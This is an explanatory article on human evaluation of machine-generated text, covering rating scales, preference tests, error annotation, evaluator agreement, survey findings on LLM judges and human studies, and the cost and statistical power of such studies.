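# Human evaluation of generated text: why it is limited, and what goes wrong with rating scales and preference tests

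## What a human evaluation of generated text consists of

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by a computer system. It covers summaries, translations, dialogue, long answers to questions, and text made from data. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a small earthquake near Beverly Hills in March 2014. The *Los Angeles Times* published the first newspaper report within three minutes because a program had inserted the incoming readings into a template.

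Developers of text generation systems need to know whether the text is good and whether a new version improves on the last. They can compute a score or ask readers. In a human evaluation, participants read one or more texts and answer questions about them (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025, *Natural Language Generation*).

### Why a computed score can miss a good text

Suppose a town council votes 7 to 4 to close the public swimming pool in March, because repairs would cost £2 million. A newspaper runs the story, and two systems each summarise it in a sentence:

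- System A: "Councillors voted 7 to 4 to shut the pool from March, citing a £2 million repair bill."
- System B: "The town pool will close in May because repairs would cost too much."

B has the wrong month. Suppose an editor writes a reference summary, the model answer that a program compares with the systems' output: "The town pool will close in March because repairs would cost £2 million." B contains 10 of the reference's 13 words, and A contains 5. B scores twice as high on word overlap despite its error, because it happens to share the editor's phrasing.

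The example is invented, but the difficulty is general. One article has many acceptable summaries, and one sentence has many acceptable translations. In conversation, acceptable replies may even differ in meaning, which van Miltenburg and Lin call the "one-to-many" problem. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections in which several people had summarised the same documents, and scored each person's summary against the other people's with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The human summaries averaged only about 25 to 29 points out of 100.

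A low score may therefore mean a bad text or just a different one. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with systems trained specifically on news summaries. GPT-3's summaries scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average, but readers clearly preferred them.

The reference may also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the error annotations from WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems that also evaluates human translations. In the 2024 data, the best system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs. In the 2022 to 2024 campaigns, annotators marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the reference segments, depending on the languages.

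ROUGE is one of many automatic metrics, programs that compute a quality score for a text, usually from its similarity to a reference. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, divide these metrics into untrained ones, which mostly count matching words and phrases, and machine-learned ones, which rely on a trained model. BLEU, long the standard in translation, counts matches, as ROUGE does. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in their context, so a synonym can raise the score. Some newer metrics need no reference and score a translation from the source sentence alone.

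An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. The researcher gives it the text and a set of criteria or a scoring guide (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). The judge usually either picks the better of two responses or gives a single response a number (*Same Judgement, Different Scores*, 2026). Both tasks come from human evaluation, and researchers commonly check metrics and judges by how well they match human answers.

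### The parts of a study

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) presents a form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation. Most of its dozens of questions concern seven things: the systems, the items, the criterion, the question asked, the response format, the evaluators and the analysis.

An evaluation that compares systems A and B can also include a person's writing, treated as the output of another system. In *References Matter*, three master's students judged summaries of 48 documents. Each document had four summaries by language models and five by people, shuffled and with no indication of who or what had written them.

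An item is what an evaluator judges at one time, either a single summary or a pair of summaries. One news story isn't enough to compare two systems, so a study needs many. A script can draw them at random, with or without keeping a balance of, say, long and short articles. Researchers sometimes pick them by hand.

The next component is the criterion, the aspect of quality being judged. An evaluator can judge fluency from the summary alone, but needs the article to judge factual accuracy, which for a summary means that nothing in it contradicts the article. Without the article, the evaluator couldn't tell that "May" is a mistake. Shimorina and Belz also distinguish correctness from goodness. Grammaticality is a matter of correctness, because a text with no grammatical errors can't be made more grammatical. Fluency is a matter of goodness, because a text may contain nothing disfluent and still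 be less fluent than another.

Evaluators learn the criterion only from the wording of the question. Some questions name it, such as "How fluent is this text?" Goyal and colleagues instead left quality undefined and asked people to judge by which summaries they would like to see when browsing the web. They did not want to impose their own idea of a good summary, and the systems' styles differed too much for one definition to fit.

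Who should evaluate a text depends on the text. Almost anyone who reads the news can judge a news summary, but judging a sentence that cites one scientific paper in another requires someone who can follow both papers. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, often do evaluations that need no expertise. Goyal and colleagues used one such platform to recruit 60 US residents to judge summaries of 100 CNN articles and 60 UK residents to judge summaries of 100 BBC articles. Each person judged the summaries of five articles, so every article had three evaluators.

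In the analysis, researchers combine the answers into a result. Goyal and colleagues took a majority vote among the three evaluators of each article, then reported how often each system was most preferred and least preferred. With ratings, researchers more often average the scores.

### Four ways to answer

The response format determines what an evaluator can tell the researchers. One evaluator's answers about the swimming pool show how the four most important formats differ.

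With a rating scale, she scores one summary at a time. She reads A and answers the question "How fluent is this text?" with a number from 1 ("not at all fluent") to 5 ("very fluent"). She gives A a 4 because the sentence is rather dense, and later gives B a 5. Some researchers use a slider from 0 to 100 instead. Others show a statement such as "This text is fluent" and ask how strongly she agrees.

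In a pairwise preference test, the evaluator sees an article with two summaries of it, one from system A and one from system B, and says which summary is better. The researchers may require a choice or let her answer that neither is better. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so if evaluators choose A's summary in 60 of 100 comparisons, A's win rate is 60%. When there are more than two systems, the evaluator can pick the best and worst summaries in the set, which is easier than ranking them all.

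In error annotation, the evaluator marks the faults in each text. She highlights "May" in B, labels it a major error, and marks nothing in A. The format is well developed in translation. In the procedure set out by *Error Span Annotation* (2024), evaluators first mark every problematic stretch of a translation as a minor or major error, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The marks give them a basis for the score. Researchers can use that score directly or calculate another from the number and severity of the marks. The instructions in *Pearmut* (2026), which presents software for running such studies, define an error as minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and major if it changes the meaning significantly or makes the text hard to understand.

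Finally, she can write a comment, called a free-text justification when it explains a rating or a choice. She writes, "B is smoother, but the article says March." This explains the 5 she gave B, her choice of A, and the word she highlighted. Researchers have to annotate comments before they can count them. Gatt and Krahmer describe a study in which nurses used a system that summarised the condition of newborns in intensive care. The researchers collected the nurses' written comments and annotated them by hand to find out which parts of the system were causing trouble.

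Studies often combine formats. Goyal and colleagues asked evaluators to choose the best and worst summaries and explain both choices in writing. Evaluators can also view texts side by side without stating a preference. In the translation protocol from *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), they see several translations of the same document together, mark the errors in each, and score each one out of 100.

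### Judging the text, or testing what it does for a reader

All four answers above are about the summary itself, so the evaluation is intrinsic. An extrinsic evaluation measures whether the text helps someone do something. In the swimming pool example, researchers could give summary A to one group of residents and summary B to another, take the summaries away, and ask when the pool closes. Residents who trusted B would say May, even if they had found it pleasant to read.

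*Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) reports a study in which people used summaries to answer questions, classify texts and judge how similar two texts were. The summaries helped more with tasks that called for an overall judgment of the text than with answering questions.

The measure of success depends on the text's purpose. For a system that wrote personalised letters urging smokers to quit, the developers counted how many recipients stopped smoking. In the GIVE Challenge, a competition between systems that wrote directions through a virtual world, the organisers recorded how long players took to finish the game.

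Gatt and Krahmer describe two related hospital studies that show how the setting affects what an evaluation can measure. In the first, doctors and nurses away from the ward read generated summaries of 45 minutes of past patient data and chose what to do next. The researchers compared their choices with those of senior specialists. The second study tested a later version on the ward with live data, where the researchers could not set a decision task for ethical reasons. Instead, they asked nurses whether the text was understandable, accurate and clinically useful. The nurses' opinions about usefulness bear on an extrinsic question, but the researchers did not measure whether the text changed care.

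### How far evaluators agree

Researchers need to know how often evaluators give different answers about the same item, which they measure with inter-annotator agreement. For example, two people might each read the same 20 summaries and say whether each one contains a factual error, and a researcher would then compare their answers.

| | Evaluator 2: error | Evaluator 2: no error | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
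| Evaluator 1: error | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluator 1: no error | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

They gave the same answer on 2 + 14 = 16 summaries, so their raw agreement is 80%. But both of them said "no error" most of the time, and two people who do that will often coincide without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two evaluators, takes this into account:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

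Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.80. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each answer. Each evaluator said "error" 20% of the time, so by chance both would say "error" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "no error" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. That makes Pₑ 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible. Kappa values have conventional labels, from "poor" to "almost perfect", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that not all researchers accept the cut-offs.

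Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha can do something similar, and it also handles more than two evaluators and missing answers, which suits studies where each person sees only some of the items. On a 100-point scale, the average gap between two scores may be easier to interpret. When Zouhar and colleagues showed professional translators one translation per screen, two translators' scores for the same text differed by 20 points on average. When a translator scored the same text again, the two scores differed by about 10 points.

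Agreement is evidence that evaluators apply a criterion consistently. As James points out, low agreement can come from a text that allows two readings, and high agreement does not establish that evaluators are measuring the right thing. For example, two people who both miss the wrong month in B agree perfectly.

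## How often researchers ask people, and what they report

In surveys of NLG research, the share of papers with a human evaluation ranges from 29% to 77%. Much of that spread comes from which papers are counted. Text generation conferences also accept papers that present a collection of texts or a theory and have no output to judge, so surveys that include those papers report a lower share.

### The older counts

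In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) screened all 578 papers from 2000 to 2019 at the two specialist NLG meetings, INLG and ENLG, which merged in 2016. They skimmed the headings and searched for words such as "human" and "eval", which left 217 candidates. On closer reading, 165 of those contained a human evaluation, which is 29% of the 578. The share is low because it is calculated over every paper at the two meetings. The definition of human evaluation was broad, covering ratings, written feedback and measurements of how well readers did a task.

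Howcroft and colleagues contrast their 29% with the 45.4% that Gkatzia and Mahamood (2015) report in *A Snapshot of NLG Evaluation Practices 2005*. That survey covered 79 papers from 2005 onwards, all describing complete systems that turn an input into a finished text. Gkatzia and Mahamood sorted evaluations into four types and counted 110 uses of a type, because many papers used more than one. In 50 of those 110 uses, or 45.4%, researchers asked people for their opinion of the text. As a share of papers, the figure is 63% (50 of 79), which makes the gap between the two surveys about twice as wide.

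The same slip affects a figure for automatic metrics. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 89 papers published in 2018 at INLG and at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. It found automatic metrics in 80% of the papers that reported experiments, and compared this with 38.2% in the earlier survey. The 38.2% is again a share of the 110 uses. Counted by paper, it is 42 out of 79, or 53%, so metrics did become more common, but from a higher starting point.

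Two smaller counts left out papers with nothing to evaluate, and both found human evaluation in a share of papers well above Howcroft's. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) counted human evaluations in 20 of the 26 generation papers at ACL in 2018 (77%). With so few papers, two more or fewer would change the share by eight points. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) covers 102 papers from ACL and INLG, after excluding eight that had no system to evaluate. People judged the output in 59 of them (58%), while 98 used automatic metrics. A 2021 survey by van der Lee and colleagues also found automatic metrics in about 95% of papers.

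### Three large surveys from 2026

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used three language models to answer yes-or-no questions about 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, including whether people had judged the output. The majority answer stood unless a fourth model corrected it against the paper's text. The researchers then narrowed the set to 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended text as output. The share of these papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The share using LLM judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation.

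To test the extraction, eleven researchers labelled 110 of the papers by hand. Their labels matched the models' 90% of the time on whether a paper had a human evaluation. The models almost never missed one, but they sometimes reported one that wasn't there, mostly in papers that weren't about NLG. The later selection of tasks removed many of those papers.

In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) found no decline in the share of papers that report a human evaluation. They searched 24,291 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, going back to 1952. They looked for phrases such as "manual evaluation", "annotators" and "Mechanical Turk", the name of a crowdwork platform, rather than asking a model. Every year since 2018, between 34% and 42% of papers have reported a human evaluation, and a statistical test on the years 2015 to 2025 showed no trend.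 The number of such papers rose from around 550 a year in 2018 and 2019 to more than 650 in 2025, in line with the growth of the field.

The steepest fall is in Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They started from 9,172 papers at five conferences between 2023 and 2025 and used keywords and then three language models to find those on long-form generation, such as dialogue, summaries and stories. Adding up their counts for each year's conferences gives the following:

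| Year | Long-form papers | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The number of papers with human evaluations rose by half between 2024 and 2025, but their share of long-form papers fell because the number of long-form papers more than doubled. Papers with human evaluation of long-form text stayed at about 20% of all papers at these conferences throughout. The mix of long-form papers has probably changed too, and many of the new ones may be of a kind that would never have used human evaluators. The totals are also somewhat too high, because 72 of the 356 selected papers that Mei and colleagues checked by hand were not about long-form generation, had no human evaluation, or both. These errors could explain the 23-point drop in share only if their rate had changed a great deal from one year to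 the next.

Translation accounts for much of the disagreement among the three surveys. It makes up more than half of the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues counted and about a quarter of Yang's, while Mei and colleagues left it out. Only 28% of translation papers in one survey and 26% in the other recruited their own evaluators. Translation researchers can use metrics that the organisers of WMT, the annual translation comparison, have already checked against large collections of human judgments, and few other tasks have anything similar. So the more translation papers a survey contains, the lower its overall share of papers that recruit evaluators, and the less a fall in other tasks will show. Schmidtová and colleagues, who included the most translation, report the lowest share and no fall, while Mei and colleagues, who included none, report the highest starting share and the largest fall.

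Changes in coverage may also hide some decline. Schmidtová and colleagues' collection covers only nine major venues from 2022 onwards, but its older part also includes workshops, where human evaluation is less common. They acknowledge that this may slightly inflate the recent figures. The share of papers with a human evaluation has probably fallen outside translation, mostly in 2025, though the number of such papers has kept growing.

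Question answering is the other task where researchers seldom use human evaluation. Yang and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the use of human evaluation when the others stay the same. Papers on translation and on question answering were each about half as likely to include human evaluation as papers on other tasks (ratios of 0.49 and 0.51). Papers on summarisation and dialogue were about 15% more likely to include it. Answers to questions are often short, so researchers can compare them with a list of correct ones. Yang and colleagues object that researchers keep doing this for long answers, where it works badly.

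Schmidtová and colleagues found human evaluations in 53% of papers at the specialist INLG conference and 36% at the general ones. When Yang and colleagues controlled for the task, the year and the use of LLM judges in the same regression, INLG papers were only 8% more likely than ACL papers to include human evaluations, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between conferences may simply arise because specialists work more often on tasks that call for human readers.

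### Whether LLM judges are replacing people

The surveys differ widely on how common LLM judges are. Schmidtová and colleagues found them in 19 papers in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025, and about three times as many papers used human evaluation in 2025. In Yang and colleagues' data for that year, more papers used LLM judges than human evaluation. The search methods explain at least part of the difference. Schmidtová and colleagues searched for the name of a language model followed by a verb of judging, as in "GPT-4 evaluates", which would miss papers that phrased it differently. They describe their counts of evaluation methods as a lower bound. Yang and colleagues used models to read the full text, which catches more, but they say some trained metrics may have been counted as judges. Yang and colleagues' higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

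In Yang's regression, papers that used an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report a human evaluation as comparable papers that didn't (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). Yang and colleagues conclude that the growing use of LLM judges doesn't mean researchers are simply replacing people with them.

That claim goes slightly beyond the evidence. The regression compares papers with each other, and researchers who take evaluation seriously may well use both methods. It can't show what researchers who used only judges would have done five years earlier. It also shows a decline only in 2025, when papers were 14% less likely to use human evaluation than in 2020, and the interval for that estimate only just excludes no change. Human evaluation became slightly less common in dialogue and summarisation as judges spread, and much less common in question answering. Judges have probably replaced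 people to some extent there, even if that is not the general pattern.

The surveys agree much more closely on what share of the papers using an LLM judge have no human evaluation. In Yang's collection, 433 of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge also had a human evaluation, which leaves 246, or 36%, without one. Schmidtová and colleagues put the figure at 38.6%, although they found far fewer LLM judges in total.

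Many papers with both human evaluation and a judge do not validate the judge by comparing its answers with people's. Yang and colleagues found such a comparison in 254 papers, which is 59% of the papers with both methods and 37% of the papers with a judge. In their abstract they report fewer than 8%, but that is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to validate. Among the papers that used both methods without comparing them, about three-quarters had people and the judge assess at least one criterion in common, so a comparison was often possible.

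Mei and colleagues tracked this overlap at one conference, EMNLP. People and a judge assessed the same criteria in 4% of papers in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues describe the practice as rising, but three yearly figures that rise and then fall are weak evidence of a trend.

Where researchers did compare a judge's scores with human ones, agreement depended on the criterion. Yang and colleagues collected the correlations reported in 70 papers that they had read by hand. A correlation of 1 means that the judge's scores rise and fall exactly with the human ones, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality, but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, where it also varied widely from study to study. Checking a judge on overall quality therefore gives a researcher little reason to trust its fluency scores.

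However, a correlation may be weak because the judge is poor at assessing fluency, or because the human scores are too inconsistent for any judge to match. The judges in these papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Ehud Reiter, whose group ran the smoking and hospital studies described earlier, thinks human scores are often weaker than those from LLM judges. In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, he proposes comparing evaluations by how well they predict what a system's real users would think of the text. Crowdworkers and students are seldom those users, and many studies that rely on them are badly designed or carelessly run. He therefore expects LLM judges to replace most studies in which crowdworkers, students or colleagues rate or rank texts on common criteria. He makes an exception for subtler qualities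 such as trust and safety. For example, when experts rated the safety of a model's replies to people struggling with their diet, his group could not get language models to reproduce the ratings reliably.

He thinks models can only partly replace people in annotating errors. A model can follow an annotation scheme that experts have worked out, as they have in translation, but somebody first has to discover what kinds of error occur. In one study he cites, legal experts marked up legal texts written by language models and found many problems that he doubts a model would have noticed. He sees no substitute for human evaluation in measuring what happens when people actually use a system.

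Reiter's argument about crowdworkers is plausible, but he offers it as a suspicion, without a study comparing judges and crowdworkers with real users. Yang's correlations can't show whether he is right either, because they use the human scores that Reiter doubts as the standard.

### What the papers leave out

Readers can only decide how far to trust a human evaluation if the paper describes it. Howcroft and colleagues divided the 165 papers they surveyed into 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion. In 98 of these the paper did not name the criterion, in 279 it did not define it, and in 311 it did not print the question that evaluators answered. The papers almost never included the instructions given to evaluators. The surveyors spent 25 to 30 minutes per paper finding what information there was.

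They also tested whether experienced readers could tell from a paper what its human evaluation had measured. Nine of them independently labelled the same ten papers, choosing from a shared list of criteria. Krippendorff's alpha for the criterion was 0.12, little better than chance. The five who agreed best with everyone else reached only 0.25 on the criterion, but 0.64 on the type of rating scale. It is usually clear from a paper that evaluators gave a score from 1 to 5, but much less clear what the score was for. Part of the disagreement arose because the list had many closely related criteria, and the researchers revised their guidelines before the final count.

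Newer papers report more, at least on some points. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details a paper could give about its human evaluation, including the guidelines, the number of evaluators, how researchers recruited and paid them, and how closely the evaluators agreed. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and used a language model to label the rest of a collection of more than 1,800. The next table compares their results from the 284 papers with those of van der Lee and colleagues for 2018.

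| Share of papers reporting | van der Lee and colleagues, 2018 | Mei and colleagues, 2024–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of evaluators | 55% | 77% |
| Evaluators' background | 18% | 71% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 12.5% | 46% |
| Statistical analysis | 33% | 9% |

The comparison is rough. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention, so a paper that called its evaluators "students" counted as describing their background. The last row does not establish a decline, because van der Lee and colleagues looked for significance tests and the later survey may have used a different criterion. In both periods, though, most papers reported an average or a win rate with nothing to indicate whether the difference could be due to chance.

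Mei and colleagues expect a typical study to give 15 or 16 of the 20 details, since some don't apply to every design. The median paper gave 7, and only five papers gave more than 13. Nearly all named their criteria, but only about half included guidelines for the evaluators or explained why they chose those criteria. Only 29% mentioned payment. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, a calculation of how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. These percentages contain some error, because in a trial on five papers the annotators matched the lead researchers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions (a kappa of 0.51).

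Researchers also do not always say how they chose the texts that people judged. *Better than Random* (2024) reports that a search of 1,404 papers from three conferences found 270 in which people judged only part of the test data. Up to 39% of those did not explain how the researchers chose that part. Researchers who picked the texts by hand could have favoured their own system without meaning to, and readers would be unable to tell.

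Reporting is often incomplete even where the criterion is hard to apply. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed human evaluations of hallucination, which usually means content in a generated text that its source does not support. They screened 12,418 papers by keyword, inspected the 150 most relevant, and studied 64 evaluations in detail. Nearly all of these defined hallucination, a clear improvement on the papers in Howcroft's survey. But only 8 gave all ten of the details that the surveyors considered essential, 14 gave fewer than half, and 11 did not state how many people had taken part.

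Researchers may also have reported agreement selectively in these papers. Agreement was high in 20 of the 64 evaluations, medium in 15, low in 2 and unreported in 27. The surveyors suggest that some researchers left out poor scores, which would make the published evaluations look more reliable than they were as a whole. However, at least one of the 27 had only one evaluator per item, so there was no agreement to measure.

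The major conferences require authors to complete a checklist that asks for the full instructions to evaluators and for details of recruitment and pay, but many papers still omit some of this information. Among 47 papers from venues with this requirement, 14 gave no guidelines and 31 did not mention pay. Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely verify the answers.

### Common and rare kinds of human evaluation

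Researchers commonly ask a few people to score or compare texts. Of the papers Mei and colleagues read by hand, 26% used yes-or-no judgments, 22% used a choice between two texts, 22% used a Likert scale and 21% used another numerical scale. The median study had three evaluators and 170 items, but the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040.

Error annotation is less common but growing. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek found that evaluators marked stretches of text in 3.7% of papers with a human evaluation in 2015 and 8% in 2025. Rating on a Likert scale rose from 13.8% to 28.7% over the same period. The figures for both methods are probably too low, because the search found only papers that used a familiar name for the method. Van der Lee and colleagues found only one example of free-text comments in the 2018 papers.

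The rarest studies are extrinsic evaluations, which test what a text does for its reader. Gkatzia and Mahamood found them in 20 of their 79 papers, about 25%, and Van der Lee and colleagues found them in three of 89, or 3%. In Howcroft's survey, which spans both periods, 35 of 478 evaluations, or 7%, measured how well people performed a task.

The fall from 25% to 3% partly reflects a change in the papers under review. Gkatzia and Mahamood chose only complete systems, which are the easiest to test with users. The 2018 sample also included work on single steps, such as turning a plan for a sentence into words. An extrinsic evaluation needs a system with a purpose and a setting in which to use it, and a program that performs one step may have neither. Extrinsic evaluations have always been scarce because they are expensive, but that doesn't explain why they became scarcer. Van der Lee and colleagues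 think the likely cause is the shift in research toward single steps.

Even an extrinsic evaluation may take place in an artificial setting, as when doctors away from the ward chose a treatment from past patient data. An impact evaluation measures what changes when people use the system in real life. One of Reiter's examples is a program that drafted medical reports, which his student evaluated by its effect on the productivity of the staff who used it. Another is the trial of the letters to smokers, which found that the letters did not work. Ratings of the letters could not have shown this. In *Future of NLG evaluation*, Reiter calls impact evaluation "incredibly rare" in the research community. He suspects that companies do more of it, but they tend to publish only the results that make their product look good, so a survey of published papers would miss much of that work.

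## What a human evaluation costs, and what it can cover

Most of the cost of a human evaluation is evaluators' pay. We can estimate it by multiplying the number of systems, the items per system, the evaluators per item, the time per judgment and the hourly rate.

Suppose a team wants to compare four summarisation systems on the same 100 news articles, which makes 400 summaries. If three people rate each summary, the team needs 1,200 judgments. If each judgment takes three minutes, the work takes 60 hours. Paying the evaluators $15 an hour costs $900, or 75 cents per judgment.

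The real bill will be higher, because crowdwork platforms charge a fee on top of the pay. A 20% fee would bring the total to $1,080. The team also has to pay people for a trial run and any screening test, and spend its own time writing instructions and checking answers. The minutes are the hardest of the five numbers to guess, so it makes sense to time a few people before setting the budget.

Evaluators may spend much of their time reading the article rather than the summary. If the article takes two of the three minutes, an evaluator who rates all four summaries in one sitting reads it only once and finishes in six minutes instead of twelve. That would halve the pay to $450. However, people who see several texts together compare them, which can change the scores a good deal.

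### Quick judgments and slow ones

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid people to find every factual error in basketball reports that computers had generated from match statistics. Annotators marked each wrong number, name or word, labelled the type of error and supplied a correction. The method costs about $30 for a 300-word report and takes half an hour of an experimenter's time.

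The $30 per report covers three annotators. Each earned $8 per report, and Amazon's 20% fee brings the total to $28.80. Thomson and Reiter set the pay at roughly $20 an hour, assuming a report takes 25 minutes. They had needed 20 to 30 minutes per report when they annotated the same texts themselves.

If the 400 summaries in the example were as long as these reports, checking them this way would cost $12,000 and take 200 hours of an experimenter's time. Paying the evaluators would cost about 13 times more than for the ratings, mostly because each judgment takes about eight times as long. This method shows exactly which statements are wrong. The annotators found 418 errors in 21 reports, about 20 in each. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators per report, which raised the cost but didn't change the results much.

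Finding suitable annotators took considerable effort. Early recruits submitted poor work or none, so Thomson and Reiter restricted the task to highly rated workers with a US bachelor's degree and set a paid test that required them to find at least 70% of the known errors in a report. Of the 18 people who took it, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three annotated all 21 reports. At 25 minutes a report, the 400 texts in the example would take three such annotators more than 160 hours each.

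Other judgments take seconds. To evaluate a model that ranks possible continuations of a text, *RankGen* (2022) offered freelancers with experience in writing, teaching or editing English $100 to choose the better continuation for each of 400 short passages. At the stated rate of $25 an hour, this allowed 36 seconds and 25 cents per passage. The researchers told applicants that they would not have to study long guidelines, mark mistakes or write feedback.

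Judgments by professionals on realistic work are far more expensive. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe an OpenAI evaluation with 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The outputs included documents, slide decks and spreadsheets. Professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. For every task, each model produced three outputs and three people graded each output. That makes 9 × 220 = 1,980 comparisons per model, or nearly 2,000 hours if a grader makes each one separately, about a year of full-time work. (Graders sometimes ranked several outputs at once, which may have saved time.)

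Patwardhan and colleagues call the evaluation expensive but give no hourly rate. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 1,980 hours for a single model would cost $99,000. Even with this much time and expertise, two graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

### How many judgments are enough

A team that can afford 1,200 judgments still has to work out whether 1,200 are enough to answer its question. This depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. A study of 100 people would find a statistically significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would find one only about 30% of the time.

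"Significant" here means that two equally good systems would produce a result this lopsided less than 5% of the time. Researchers often treat 80% power as the minimum for a study worth running.

Now suppose that B's true win rate is only 55%. The number of comparisons needed follows from three facts:

- If the systems were equally good, the win rate in a sample of n comparisons would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. With 100 comparisons, that is 5 percentage points.
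- To be significant at the 5% level, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.
- To have an 80% chance of getting past that mark, the true win rate has to be about 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

The five-point lead must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 28 and n = 784

The same calculation for other win rates gives these approximate figures, with costs at the 75 cents per judgment of the earlier example:

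| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 52% | 4,900 | $3,700 |
| 55% | 780 | $590 |
| 60% | 200 | $150 |
| 65% | 90 | $70 |
| 70% | 50 | $40 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons. The figures are for one pair of systems, and four systems make six pairs.

With only 100 comparisons, a study has roughly a 15% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. A system needs at least 61 wins out of 100 to reach significance, so a study that does detect the difference will overstate the win rate by at least 6 points. Card and colleagues warn that when researchers publish only their significant results, small studies fill the literature with exaggerated differences.

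The 780 comparisons also have to be independent. If three people each judge the same 260 pairs, they make 780 judgments, but their answers will be similar because they read the same texts. With a correlation of 0.3 between the answers on a pair, the 780 judgments give about as much information as 780/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or 490, independent ones. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to have one person judge each of 780 pairs. The team can still give a small share of the pairs to several people to measure agreement. Spreading the work over many evaluators keeps the result from depending on the tastes of a few.

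Published studies are mostly much smaller. Card and colleagues examined 41 papers from the 2019 EMNLP conference and found that 69% of the experiments with Likert ratings used 100 items or fewer, so the median was at most 100. Only 18% used more than 200. Mei and colleagues found a higher median of 170 for 2024 and 2025, but 170 independent comparisons give 80% power only if the true win rate is about 61% or higher.

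Ratings have no equally simple formula, because evaluators differ in strictness and texts differ in quality. Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher assumes a difference between the systems and a realistic amount of variation, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned statistical test on each. The share of significant results is the power. The assumed difference should come from earlier studies or a pilot, and it is best to try several values. Using the study's own result afterwards doesn't work, because a large difference that arose by chance would make the power look high.

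Card and colleagues ran such simulations with the variation they found in several large sets of ratings. The most common design in the 41 papers they reviewed was 100 items with three evaluators each, as in the $900 example. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, this design had too little power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.2 points took ten or more evaluators per item. For the four systems in the example, ten evaluators per item would mean 4,000 judgments and cost $3,000. The simulations used only the datasets that Card and colleagues could obtain, so the exact thresholds may not hold for every task.

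Better evaluators would help only up to a point. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) imagined a perfect annotator who always gives a translation the average score a large crowd would give it. Even with this annotator, a system's average score depends on which sentences are in the sample, because the system translates some better than others. They calculated that the annotator would need to make at least 10,000 judgments to detect a one-point difference between systems on a 100-point scale. By comparison, the five best Chinese-to-English systems at WMT in 2019 were within three points of each other.

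Wei and Jia used 95% power, which is stricter than usual. At 80%, the number would fall to around 6,000. They also treated the two systems' scores as unrelated. When both systems translate the same sentences, researchers can compare them sentence by sentence, which cancels out some of the variation and lowers the number further, though it would still be far larger than in a typical study.

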